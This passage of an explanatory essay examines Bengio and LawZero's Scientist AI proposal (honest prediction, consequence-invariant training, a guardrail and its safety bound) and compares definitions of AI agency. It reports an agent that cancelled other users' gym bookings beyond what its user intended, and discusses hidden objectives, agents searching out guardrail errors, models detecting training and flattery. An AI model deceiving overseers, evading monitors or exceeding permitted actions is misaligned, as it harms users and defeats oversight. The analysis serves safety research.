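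For Scientist AI, the evidence is the whole training set, and the initial view favours theories with short descriptions. Nobody can calculate that posterior exactly, so developers would train a neural network with a loss (a penalty for error) that reaches zero only when every answer matches it. Bengio and colleagues call such answers honest because they depend on the evidence, not on what would happen if somebody heard them. An honest answer can still be wrong if the evidence is poor.

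LawZero concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, since more computing power brings the predictor closer to the honest target. This conclusion applies only to the danger that the predictor itself will mislead people, because a more accurate predictor would also be more useful to someone planning a crime.

### Training that ignores consequences

Honest targets aren't enough if developers accidentally reward the predictor for its effects. For example, they might test two versions by publishing each one's forecasts of bank failures in a different country. One version's gloomy forecasts frighten depositors, who withdraw their money, and several banks fail as predicted. If the developers then keep the version with the better record, they have selected a predictor for causing bank failures, though they only wanted accuracy.

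Consequence-invariant training forbids this because it applies to the choice between versions as well as to each update to the network. Developers can still record the failures, and that a forecast preceded them, in the data for a later training run. In that run, the failures are events to explain, and no version gets credit for them.

The rule would be easier to follow in a laboratory than in a business. A company that sold predictors and kept the versions its customers renewed would be selecting for effects on customers, as Google may do with its maps. Bengio and colleagues also exclude this kind of selection, so a seller would have to choose versions by tests on fixed data, even when another version sold better.

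Consequence invariance also has a mathematical definition. Possible futures that are equally likely given the past can be swapped with one another, for instance by exchanging heads and tails in every future coin toss. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike.

In the paper's example, a marker moves one step left or right along a number line, and the published prediction influences which way it goes. A predictor that treats left and right as mirror images can't steer the marker to +5 from every starting point, because any pull towards +5 on one side of zero comes with an equal pull towards −5 on the other. It could still steer the marker to zero, which is its own mirror image. The mathematical condition therefore removes a preference only where the favoured future has an equally likely counterpart. Few real disasters have an obvious counterpart,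 so the simple rule against rewarding the predictor for consequences probably matters more in practice.

### A readable scaffold and a guardrail

The predictor returns probabilities and keeps no memory from one question to the next. A scaffold, written as ordinary code that people can read and audit, does any searching, planning or acting. This would restore the separation between calculating and executing that Karnofsky assumed and that today's training methods blur.

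In Lu and Bengio's example, a scaffold proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair the fault, interrupt an essential service or open a new security hole. Thresholds fixed in advance then determine whether the scaffold installs the patch, asks a person or does something safer. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), LawZero wants the system's first job to be serving as this general kind of guardrail for agents such as Claude and Gemini.

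The July paper contains a precise rule for when to withhold an answer. The guardrail compares the chance of harm if the scaffold releases the answer with the chance if it doesn't, using log-odds as the Beam formula does:

```
chance of harm if withheld:   0.1%
chance of harm if released:   0.3%
rise in log-odds:             about 1.1
```

With the limit set at 0.5, the scaffold would withhold this answer. But many answers that each fall under the limit can together raise the risk a lot. Suppose 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of some harm by 0.01, so that all of them pass. If their effects add up, the log-odds rise by 10, which takes the chance of harm from 0.1% to about 96%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit for the deployment as a whole. They acknowledge that checking each answer doesn't ensure that the system stays within this second limit, so somebody has to verify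 that separately or assume it.

The rule also treats withholding as the safe choice, but withholding the software patch may not be safe, since it would leave the original fault open to attackers.

Some failures can be prevented without a predictor. Lu and Bengio describe a man in Australia who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked his agent whether it could move him up. The agent discovered that the booking system let it cancel other people's reservations, and tested this by removing the person at the front. He told it to undo the change, but it couldn't. A predictor might have flagged the action, but an ordinary permission check in the gym's software would have stopped it. Lu and Bengio therefore treat the predictor as one layer of protection, alongside limits on access, independent checks and monitoring. People also have to act on warnings. In the Hugging Face incident,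 a team at OpenAI noticed some of the agents' messages in late May, but the tests continued until security monitoring prompted a wider investigation on 19 July.

### The safety bound

Training involves chance, because the network starts with random connections and sees its data in a random order. Two runs of the same recipe will produce different predictors, and one of them might be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than the limit for the whole deployment. They prove this bound:

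```
chance that training yields a dangerous predictor  ≤  C_bad × R_shell
```

R_shell describes the networks before training. Every network that the random start could produce is sorted into a band by how far its answers are from the honest target. Some share of the networks in each band is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of those shares.

Training may make dangerous predictors more common within a band than they were at the start, and C_bad is the largest factor by which it does so in any band. If at most one in a billion networks in each band is dangerous at the start, and training multiplies that share by at most a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

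The proof starts with a single band, where the share of trained predictors that are dangerous is at most C_bad times the starting share, and so at most C_bad × R_shell. Every trained predictor belongs to some band, so the overall chance that one is dangerous is an average over the bands and can't exceed the same limit.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem follows by algebra once one accepts that C_bad has a limit. The whole difficulty is showing that the two numbers are small.

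### Whether the two numbers are small

Their argument about R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. They imagine the predictor as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could severely harm 100 users, but only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 messages to each. If 1% of the predictors in a band would make any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 1 in 10^20,000. They offer this only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

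The example depends heavily on the errors being independent, though. Neural networks often make many errors for the same reason. Suppose one predictor in a million treats affectionate messages as harmless. That single mistake could lead it to approve all 10,000 messages. R_shell would then be at least one in a million, however improbable 10,000 separate errors might be. With C_bad at a thousand, the bound would rise to one in a thousand.

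C_bad is even harder to estimate. Consequence-invariant training gives the network no reward for doing harm, so Bengio and colleagues expect dangerous predictors to become more common only by accident. This is a good reason to expect a smaller C_bad than under reinforcement learning, but it doesn't provide a value. Training can produce abilities that random networks almost never have, such as a command of French. Comparing networks with similar losses removes part of that effect, but the comparison is very hard to carry out because so few random networks predict well that nobody could collect a sample of them to inspect.

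The guarantee therefore depends most on the assumption that training doesn't strongly favour dangerous predictors. If C_bad were a billion, an R_shell of one in a billion would guarantee nothing. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly in practice. Testers could refute a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any wouldn't confirm the claim. Methods from statistical physics might help estimate how often such rare cases occur.

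For readers who reject the assumption about C_bad, the paper has a simpler fallback argument. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the honest posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the predictor becomes safe too. This argument doesn't cover the imperfect predictors that training produces before that point, and any real predictor will be imperfect.

In the April interview, Bengio described the danger as "astronomically unlikely". The published theorem supports the more modest claim that the danger is small if the product of two unmeasured numbers is small. The theorem is still useful because critics can see from it exactly which claims to dispute.

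### What the paper leaves open

Bengio and colleagues are unusually explicit about what they haven't shown. Their argument covers one danger, a predictor whose own errors add up to the pursuit of a harmful outcome. It does not establish any of the following:

- That the evidence is good enough. If the training data contain no sign that a chemical is poisonous, an honest predictor won't recognise the hazard.
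- That the designers have chosen the right harms to guard against, which the paper treats as a difficult decision for people to make.
- That people will use the predictor well. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons".
- That the predictor will avoid isolated honest mistakes, some of which could be costly.
- That it will withstand trick questions, or data that someone has rigged to steer its answers.
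- That several predictors will be safe when they interact.
- That an agent built on top of the predictor will be safe.

Only the last of these bears directly on the step from tool to agent, and for a staged plan it is the largest omission.

### A search hidden inside the predictor

Hubinger and colleagues' worry about hidden searches also applies here, because a predictor with its own objective could give accurate answers until a false answer served that objective.

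Bengio and colleagues reply that the source of the errors doesn't matter. To cause serious harm, the network would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. The loss penalises those errors, training never rewards the network for their effects, and the network has no memory for keeping track of a plan.

The point about memory is weaker than it looks, because a network that applies the same hidden objective to every question can give coordinated answers without remembering any of them, just as two people with the same prejudice will make similar decisions without consulting each other. The penalty also depends on how many training questions concern the relevant dangers. If only a tiny fraction do, a network could get them all wrong and still have a low loss. Bengio and colleagues require that safety questions carry a meaningful weight in training, which helps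 if the developers know what to ask.

### Knowledge without words

A model may also contain information that its answers don't reveal. Researchers call the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge". For example, a network reading a factory's sensors might internally detect the pattern of a gas leak but still answer that nothing is wrong, because most of the reports in its training data described normal conditions.

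Separating claims from facts helps with this. The predictor uses one form for "there is a leak" and another for "the manager reported no leak", and people can ask about either. The Explainer also has to give the reasons for a prediction in ordinary language, and training penalizes the network when an explanation doesn't support its conclusion.

Bengio and colleagues concede that this is only a partial solution. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse without being able to say why, and a network could have a lot of knowledge like that. They fall back on the argument that hidden knowledge is dangerous only if it leads to coordinated errors, which they expect to be rare. So this reply, like the one about hidden searches, depends on R_shell and C_bad.

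### Forecasts that come true because someone made them

The bank forecasts raise a problem even when training no longer rewards the predictor for the consequences of its forecasts. Suppose that if the predictor publishes a 5% chance of failure, depositors stay calm and the chance is 5%, but if it publishes 90%, they panic and the chance is 90%. Both forecasts are accurate, so accuracy doesn't determine which one to publish.

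LawZero's solution is to ask the predictor what the chance of failure would be if the published figure were q. The predictor answers for different values of q, and the scaffold looks for values where the answer equals q. Here it would find 5% and 90%. In the July paper, the scaffold may then choose between them by a written rule, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm. Fornasiere and colleagues had earlier suggested a rule that ignores the consequences, such as choosing the forecast that is least definite about the future.

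This seems a good way to handle the problem. Somebody has to decide whether the public hears 5% or 90%, and a written rule at least lets people see who decided and why. But the approach works only if the predictor answers the conditional questions correctly, and how to ensure that is an open problem, according to Fornasiere and colleagues.

### Building the agent

A forum post, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, objects that a Scientist AI asked how to cure cancer might list steps that include building an agent to do it. This applies Armstrong's argument about tools to LawZero. The predictor itself doesn't write plans, so a person or program would have to propose "build an agent to cure cancer" and ask how likely it is to succeed. But a scaffold that tries out thousands of plans and keeps the most promising may well generate that one.

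Wiblin put a related criticism to Bengio, that it would be too easy to turn the predictor into an agent by asking it which action would achieve a goal. Bengio now proposes to do so on purpose. In rough outline:

```
for each possible action:
    ask the predictor:  how likely is it to achieve the user's goal?
    ask the predictor:  how likely is it to cause harm?
discard any action whose chance of harm is too high
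carry out the remaining action most likely to achieve the goal
```

This is Tallinn's "master" program with a safety check added, but a search for good actions is also a search for errors in the check. Suppose the predictor wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000. It would almost certainly block a single harmful proposal, but an agent that tries 10,000 variations, each with an independent chance of approval, has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved.

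Bengio recognises this problem and compares it to people finding prompts that get past a chatbot's safeguards. He considers the guardrail hopeless against an agent trained separately to defeat it. He proposes making the agent and the guardrail the same network, answering different questions, and training them together. The predictor would estimate how far to trust each of its answers, and training would steer the agent away from actions the guardrail is unsure about. If that worked, the agent would no longer find more of the guardrail's mistakes by searching harder.

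The idea is sensible, but the published guarantee seems unlikely to carry over to it unchanged. The July paper forbids any training signal that rewards a predictor for the actual or predicted consequences of its answers. An agent, however, has to favour actions because of their predicted consequences. If only the scaffold chooses actions, the predictor's training can still follow the rule, but the scaffold's search can exploit the predictor's errors. If developers train the predictor network itself to choose actions, they seem to bring back the kind of signal that the proof excludes. Bengio says that modified training can provide the same kind of guarantee, and he may be right, but this will need its own proof.

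Even if LawZero's predictor does everything its designers hope, the step from predictor to agent would still need separate evidence. But the plan has an advantage over adding a scaffold to an ordinary language model, because a trustworthy predictor would help people better judge the agent's proposals.

### Experiments, money and time

LawZero is pursuing two kinds of experiment, according to 80,000 Hours' summary of the interview *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026). In one, researchers train small Scientist AI models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same data. In the other, they further train existing open models to behave more like a Scientist AI, which could quickly show whether honesty improves without a loss of ability.

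The July paper proposes tests of its assumptions but doesn't report results from a trained predictor. LawZero's list of publications includes an experiment on ordinary language models, which found that they can recognise random noise in their internal activity and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. Developers have used dropout in training, so a model might be able to tell that it is being trained without any clue in the text. This is relevant to the fear that a model could behave well only during training, but it doesn't show whether LawZero's method produces a more honest model.

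Critics also doubt that Scientist AI will arrive in time to matter, because the leading companies are moving fast and matching them is expensive. LawZero's funding has grown quickly. It had raised US$30 million at its launch and more than US$35 million by August 2025, according to Hemmadi's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (2025). By September 2026 it had received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The chip maker NVIDIA has also donated computing resources. But a full-scale model would cost billions, and Bengio told Wiblin that LawZero couldn't build the agent alone, because the agent would need about as much computing as the most advanced models of the day.

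He expects the guardrail to need less, because predicting harm is a narrower job. This is somewhat at odds with his point that an agent can find loopholes in a monitor less capable than itself. A small guardrail could still catch careless agents, or agents that aren't trying to get past it, and such agents may cause most of the near-term harm.

Bengio also argues that the method would be cheap for companies to adopt, because they could keep their network designs and most of their training techniques and change only the objective and the format of the data. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), an outside assessment of the 2025 proposal, is less encouraging, however, noting that most approaches that aim for safety by design either avoid neural networks or depart significantly from the standard recipe for advanced models. LawZero has kept the neural network, but changing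 the objective and converting the whole training set are big steps for a company to risk while racing its competitors.

Because time is short, LawZero aims to have something useful ready at every point, starting with a rough guardrail and improving it as the research advances. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The quickest way to make one would be to start from an existing language model, but the proof doesn't cover that route, because the July paper requires a predictor that has never been an ordinary language model. The version most likely to be ready in time therefore has no guarantee, and people would have to judge it by testing it, as they do any other model.

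## What makes a system an agent

Testing whether a predictor has become an agent requires a definition of "agent", and researchers have never agreed on one. In 1995 the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings warned that "agent" might become a "noise term". Bent (2025) argues in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* that something close to this has happened, citing two papers from one AI conference. The agents in one paper are language models that make medical decisions together, while those in the other are programs that learn to play games such as hide-and-seek.

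Some definitions of an agent depend on which kind of explanation best fits a system's behaviour, while others list properties that an agent must have. This disagreement complicates a plan to build tools first, because a developer could avoid a rule about agents by choosing a convenient definition.

### Explaining behaviour by goals

According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system is an agent if the best way to predict its behavior is to take what he called the intentional stance. An observer who takes this stance treats the system as a rational agent, and expects it to do whatever would best serve its goals if its beliefs were true. The observer could instead take the physical stance, and predict the system's behavior from its construction and the laws of physics.

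In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly predict the curve of a falling stone's path, which saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain. The intentional stance works much better for a game-playing computer. Nobody can follow all its calculations by hand, but an opponent who assumes that it wants to win can guess that it will take an undefended queen. The thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "switch on the heating below 20 degrees" and the goal "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

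Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal, on the assumption that it usually takes one of the best actions for that goal. They begin with even odds and update them according to how well each kind of description predicts what the system did:

```
                             P(behaviour if agent)
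chance it is an agent = -----------------------------------------------
                        P(behaviour if agent) + P(behaviour if device)
```

Each probability is an average over many possible agents or devices, so an explanation counts for less if it is one of a vast number the observer would have accepted.

In a test of this idea, a triangle moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Treated as a device, the triangle could react only to its last move and to whatever was in front of it, which still allows about 280 trillion rules. Treated as an agent, it had only four possible goals, one for each balloon.

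| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy journey was better evidence of a goal than the direct one because its balloon was hard to reach, and a triangle that only reacted to walls would have been unlikely to get there.

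In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device explanation was better if the observer assumed that an agent keeps a single goal throughout, but the agent explanation was much better if the observer allowed an occasional change of goal. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result is subjective because it depends on the observer's assumptions. This is a serious limitation for safety work, because a system pursuing a goal missing from the observer's list may look like a device.

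### Changing what actions do

A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but nobody would call it an agent. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Discovering Agents* to criticize Orseau's method, which is based only on what a system actually does and so might attribute a goal to something that fits a task by luck. They also point out that the method is of little use when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, because no goal could describe the choice more briefly than simply stating it.

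"Discovering Agents" proposes that agents are systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent in this sense, because it will change them once it learns that customers have become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe is not, because it would stay the same size if someone widened the pipe.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the idea with a mouse that can go left or right on ice. A quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the side it didn't choose. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time.

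```
chance of getting the cheese
going right:   0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1  =  70%
going left:    0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9  =  30%
```

The mouse should go right, where the cheese usually is. If the experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it will switch to going left if it is an agent. It will also switch if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose three times out of four, since it will set off left in order to land on the right.

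The same method can separate ends from means. Suppose the experimenters give the mouse cheese equally often wherever it lands. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

The slippery ice example suggests a good way to tell apart Drexler's two kinds of adviser, only one of which takes the client's reaction into account. If both learn that the shopkeeper with the high heating bill always does the opposite of what people recommend, an adviser trying to get insulation installed will argue against it, while one answering the question will still recommend it. The experimenter has to change only what happens when the adviser speaks, not the facts about heating, because both advisers should change their answer if insulation stops saving money.

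Thermostats fail Kenton's test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most networks trained by reinforcement learning. Training in a different environment would have produced different behaviour, but the finished network, whose connections no longer change, generally won't adapt.

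Language models complicate this because they can respond to new information in the prompt, even though their connections are usually fixed after training too. A model that reads that a card payment has failed may try a bank transfer instead. In an experiment by Højmark and colleagues, copies of o3 behaved differently after learning different things about their grader. This resembles Kenton's test, though the experiment changed the model by further training.

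The result also depends on which parts of a system the researcher includes. Some reinforcement-learning programs have a "critic", which estimates the reward that each action would bring, and an "actor", which takes the action with the highest estimate. A researcher who treated only the critic as making decisions could conclude that the program isn't trying to influence the world, since the critic only tries to make accurate estimates. But the two parts together choose actions to gain reward. An inspector who looked at the online shop's three umbrella-pricing programs separately would make the same mistake.

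### Lists of properties

Other researchers avoid a single test and list the properties that make a system more of an agent. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, give four:

- Underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so.
- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without a person stepping in.
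- Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

A researcher compiling a literature review with a search engine has to choose the queries, open the papers and take the notes. A system that needs only the topic is more of an agent, even though the job is the same. Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but they can do little except what their makers intended. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agents in use, adopts the same four properties.

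Bengio and colleagues describe three pillars of agency: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the ways a system can act on the world. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, may be very intelligent but has hardly any affordances. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another. A chess program has it because it favours winning over losing. A language model that has only learned to predict text doesn't have it, but usually acquires some when developers train it to follow instructions and please people. A scaffold, the software built around a model, can also supply a goal in the prompt.

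Bengio and colleagues set a low bar for preferences. They say an image classifier has no preference if it learns only to match the evidence, but gains one if its developers give one category twice the weight. By that standard, a cancer-screening program acquires a preference when a hospital decides that missing a tumour is worse than a false alarm. This may be a preference about which answer to give, but it needn't lead the program to influence what happens to the patient. Preferences about what happens in the world matter much more for a staged plan.

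*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) builds on Kenton's test. It defines "functional agency" as the ability to generate actions towards an objective, to represent how actions lead to outcomes, and to adapt when that relationship changes. The paper grades each ability separately. For the second, a language model represents which responses tend to go with which prompts, a self-driving car has a model of how steering will change its position, and people can also imagine what would have happened if they had acted otherwise. A system can have functional agency without choosing its own goals.

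Bent sets a minimum standard for agents and treats agency above it as a matter of degree. To qualify, a system must make a lasting and measurable difference to its environment, pursue objectives through plans with several steps, and keep a record of its surroundings that influences its decisions. Systems that qualify differ in how well they interact with their environment, handle complex goals, stay consistent over time, learn, and work without guidance. An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner qualifies because it maps the house and returns to its charger, but it scores poorly on learning.

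In *From Recommender to Actor*, Rashid (2026) focuses on when an output stops being advice and becomes an act. Rashid proposes four criteria, which a companion essay, *When the Machine Starts to Act*, restates as questions: causal efficacy (can the system change something outside itself?), autonomy (does it choose the means?), irreversibility (would the consequences be hard to undo?) and moral salience (do the consequences matter for people, rights, resources, institutions or trust?). If the answers are yes, somebody has delegated real authority to a machine.

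### The definitions applied to six systems

These definitions are easier to compare when applied to the same cases. The thermostat controls a heater, and the route planner displays a route for a driver to follow. The chess engine plays against people online. The chatbot has had the usual training to be helpful. In one case it can only write replies, and in the other it runs in a loop, with a bank account and instructions to run a household's finances. The predictor has learned from past data to forecast share prices accurately, but traders act on its forecasts, so the forecasts move the prices.

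| Definition | Thermostat | Route planner | Chess engine | Chatbot without tools | Chatbot with bank account | Market-moving predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance (Dennett) | Borderline | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes | Yes, as an honest forecaster |
| Agent or device (Orseau) | About even | Probably | Yes | Unclear | Probably | Unclear |
| Adapts to changed effects (Kenton) | Not by itself | Not by itself | Depends on design | Needs testing | Probably | Not by itself |
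| Four properties (Chan) | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Three pillars (Bengio) | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Minimum standard (Bent) | No | No | Arguable | No | Yes | No |
| Functional agency (Miehling) | No | Arguable | Some | Some | More | Arguable |
| Advice or act (Rashid) | No | No | No | No | Yes | Arguable |

The researchers themselves classified only a few of these cases. Miehling and colleagues exclude the thermostat, for example, and Bent excludes simple chatbots. The other entries are based on the definitions as written, and several could reasonably move up or down a step.

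### Calculating without acting

The definitions disagree most about the route planner. Assuming that it wants the shortest journey lets someone predict very well what it will display, so it counts as an agent under the intentional stance and probably under Orseau's calculation. Karnofsky's tool would count for the same reason.

Yet neither system chooses its output for the effect it will have. The planner recalculates when a road closes, but it would show the same route to a driver who always did the opposite. Kenton's test detects this difference and Orseau's calculation doesn't, which is a good reason to prefer Kenton's test when deciding whether something is still a tool. The planner also ranks low on the lists by Chan and Bengio, but that is because it leaves the driving to someone else. Under Miehling's definition, whether the planner is an agent depends on whether displaying a route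 counts as an action.

The thermostat has the opposite combination. It acts on the world without asking anyone, but it can't plan or adapt, and its makers specified everything it does. None of the definitions clearly counts it as an agent on its own. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2024) points out that an older textbook definition does, because it covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. That definition is too broad to be useful here, because a rule that treated thermostats as agents would either ban harmless devices or permit almost everything.

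Two chess engines can be equally strong but differ in how easily they adapt. One might search ahead, using a description of the rules to work out where each move leads. The other might be a network that proposes a move directly from the position. If the rules changed so that the first player to lose their queen won, the searching engine could start giving away its queen as soon as someone updated its description of the rules, while the network would keep protecting its queen until someone retrained it. Under Kenton's definition, only the searching engine is an agent by itself. Under Rashid's, neither engine performs the kind of act that matters, because losing a game changes very little outside the board.

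### Whether talking is acting

A chatbot without tools can't pay a bill, which is enough for Bent to rule it out as an agent. It falls in the middle on Chan's and Bengio's lists, because training has given it some goal-directedness and it can work out how to do a task from a vague request. According to *The AI Agent Index*, chatbots usually cause harm through people who act on what they read, for example by running malicious code that a model wrote, whereas an agent can break into a website itself.

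A person who has to act on a chatbot's answer before it has any effect may notice a problem and stop, but this protection is weaker if the chatbot has learned to say whatever will persuade that person. Bengio and colleagues count influence over human operators as an affordance, even for a system confined to a closed computing environment. The table has to list the chatbot as "needs testing" under Kenton's test because two chatbots with the same permissions could differ in whether they choose their answers to be correct or to get a reaction, like the two advisers to the contrary shopkeeper.

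Giving the chatbot a bank account largely ends the disagreement over whether it is an agent, because it then acts directly, chooses the means, keeps a record of what has happened, and can try another method when a payment fails. However, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) argues that current AI systems lack genuine agency because they work within the rigid limits of pre-programmed objectives.

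That description doesn't fit the program that learned to run to the end of a level when its developers wanted it to reach a coin, because nobody programmed it to seek the end of the level. Formosa and colleagues are also concerned with the moral status of AI, where it may matter a great deal whether agency is genuine. It matters less when the concern is harm to people, such as a family losing its savings. Chan and colleagues address the related worry that calling software an agent excuses the people behind it. They distinguish agency from responsibility, and compare a developer to an employer, who can be liable for harm done by a carelessly hired employee.

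### Moving the world by predicting it

The market-moving predictor is the hardest case. Its forecasts affect people's savings, and nobody can reverse all the trades that follow, so it seems to meet three of Rashid's criteria. Autonomy is the doubtful one, because the predictor reports what it expects and doesn't choose a means to any end. For the same reason it ranks low on Bengio's list, provided it has no preference between prices. The intentional stance works well if the observer assumes the predictor wants to be accurate. There would be cause for alarm only if some other assumption, such as that the predictor wants bank shares to fall, explained its forecasts better.

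Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the answer changes when the training process is included. They count a critic that only estimates rewards as an agent whose objective is accuracy, and a predictor taken together with its training is similar. As with the forecasts of bank failures, that objective extends to the market only if the developers score forecasts against prices that the forecasts have moved.

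A connection of this kind is easy to miss. To stop recommendation systems from nudging people towards extreme opinions, some researchers had proposed rewarding a system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of real clicks. Kenton and colleagues found that this may not work if developers build the model from past clicks, because those clicks reflect how people reacted to earlier recommendations. If people had reacted differently, the model would be different, and so would the recommendations that the system learned to make. The system would still be adapting to its influence on people, even though it was never rewarded for a real click.

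Inspectors should look at both the finished program and the process that produces and updates it. The program alone may be a harmless predictor while the company's monthly retraining selects forecasts that move the market. This is why LawZero's rule against rewarding a predictor for the consequences of its predictions applies to the whole process. Inspecting only the larger process would also be misleading, because even a thermostat is an agent when its designers are included, and that doesn't make the thermostat dangerous.

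### A line or a matter of degree

Most of these researchers treat agency as a matter of degree. Chan and colleagues deliberately avoid a yes-or-no definition, and Kapoor and colleagues found that many others do the same. The factors Kapoor and colleagues collected from existing definitions include how complex the environment is, how little supervision the system needs, and whether the model itself decides which step comes next. Miehling and colleagues describe a spectrum but exclude thermostats from it. Bent sets a minimum standard for agency and treats it as a matter of degree above that minimum.

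The chatbot that ends up with a bank account is a good argument for treating agency as a matter of degree. Its owner might first let it search the web, then fill in forms, then make payments under 20 euros, and later remove the limit. It is much more of an agent at the end than at the start, but no single step seems to turn it from a tool into an agent. Rashid's threshold avoids part of this problem because it applies to acts, so the same system is below the threshold when it checks a balance and above it when it sends the rent to a stranger.

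Degrees don't make lines useless. People become adults gradually, but the law still sets an age for voting, and the line works because it is easy to check someone's age. Agency has no single quantity like that. A staged plan therefore needs to measure several things and to avoid adding them up, as an example with invented scores out of ten illustrates:

```
                         affor-    goal-          intelli-
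                         dances    directedness   gence      average   lowest
chatbot without tools      1           6             9         5.3        1
small booking agent        5           6             5         5.3        5
chatbot + bank account     7           6             9         7.3        6
```

The chatbot and the booking agent have the same average score, though only the booking agent can spend money. Bengio and colleagues argue that the gravest dangers require all three pillars, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. If they are right, the lowest score is a better guide to these dangers than the average.

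But a low score may not protect people for long. Connecting the chatbot to a bank might take an afternoon, and it would raise the chatbot's lowest score from 1 to 6. Anyone who relies on limited affordances therefore has to control who can extend them. They should also study a very capable chatbot with no tools as a system one step away from being a powerful agent.

A system can also move into a new stage too gradually for anyone to notice. If a company raises its agent's spending limit by 10% every month, no single increase looks like a new stage, but after two years the limit is almost ten times as high. The company should compare each proposed increase with the last thoroughly tested arrangement, not just last month's. The same applies to small rounds of further training, which could gradually make a model more goal-directed without any one update attracting attention.

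The most useful place to draw a line may be where mistakes become hard to undo, the part of Rashid's account that a staged plan can use most easily. A bank knows which transfers it can recall, and a rule requiring human approval for the others will work even if the bank, the developer and the regulator disagree about whether the software is an agent. The rule also fits Gans's argument for learning by doing, which depends on being able to withdraw. Like LawZero's guardrail, it would need a cumulative limit, since many small trades may be harmful together even if each is easy to reverse.

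Affordances are the easiest part to check, because an inspector can look them up in the software and its permissions. Goal-directedness isn't recorded anywhere, so checking for it takes an experiment. Two models with the same permissions may differ in whether they choose their words for the effects those words will have.

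## Whether a system's goals are its own

A self-driving car chooses its lane and speed, and finds another route when a road closes, but its passenger chooses the destination. Engineers call the car autonomous because it works without human guidance. Totschnig (2019), in *Fully autonomous AI*, contrasts this with the usual philosophical sense of the word, which goes back to Kant. In that sense, a machine would be autonomous only if it decided for itself what goals to pursue.

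The airport is a delegated goal, one that a user or developer gave the system on purpose. A system's own goal is one that nobody gave it on purpose, or one that it keeps when its instructions change. A delegated goal can become the system's own under the second condition. If developers deliberately train a model to promote animal welfare, and it carries on after they tell it to stop, they no longer control the goal even though they gave it to the model.

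*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) places freedom over means and freedom over goals on one scale with three levels. The top level is AI that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. This could mislead anyone planning AI in stages, because it suggests that a system develops its own goals only after it has gained every other freedom. A chatbot that has learned to flatter users pursues a goal its developers never intended, even though it can only write replies. A self-driving car has a good deal of freedom on the motorway but no such goal. People decide how much freedom over means to grant a system, and can look up what they decided, but they don't decide when it acquires a goal of its own. A staged plan therefore needs checks for such goals at every stage, including the tool stage.

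The distinction between a delegated goal and a system's own goal is less clear when the delegated goal is very broad. In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to Totschnig, Dennis (2020) imagines a system that makes paper clips until the world has enough and then switches to another useful product. Its final goal, serving humanity, never changes, but Dennis expects that many people would call it fully autonomous and isn't sure they would be wrong. Anyone who delegates a goal that broad leaves nearly every important choice to the system, and should probably be about as cautious as if the goal were the system's own.

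### What a system was selected for

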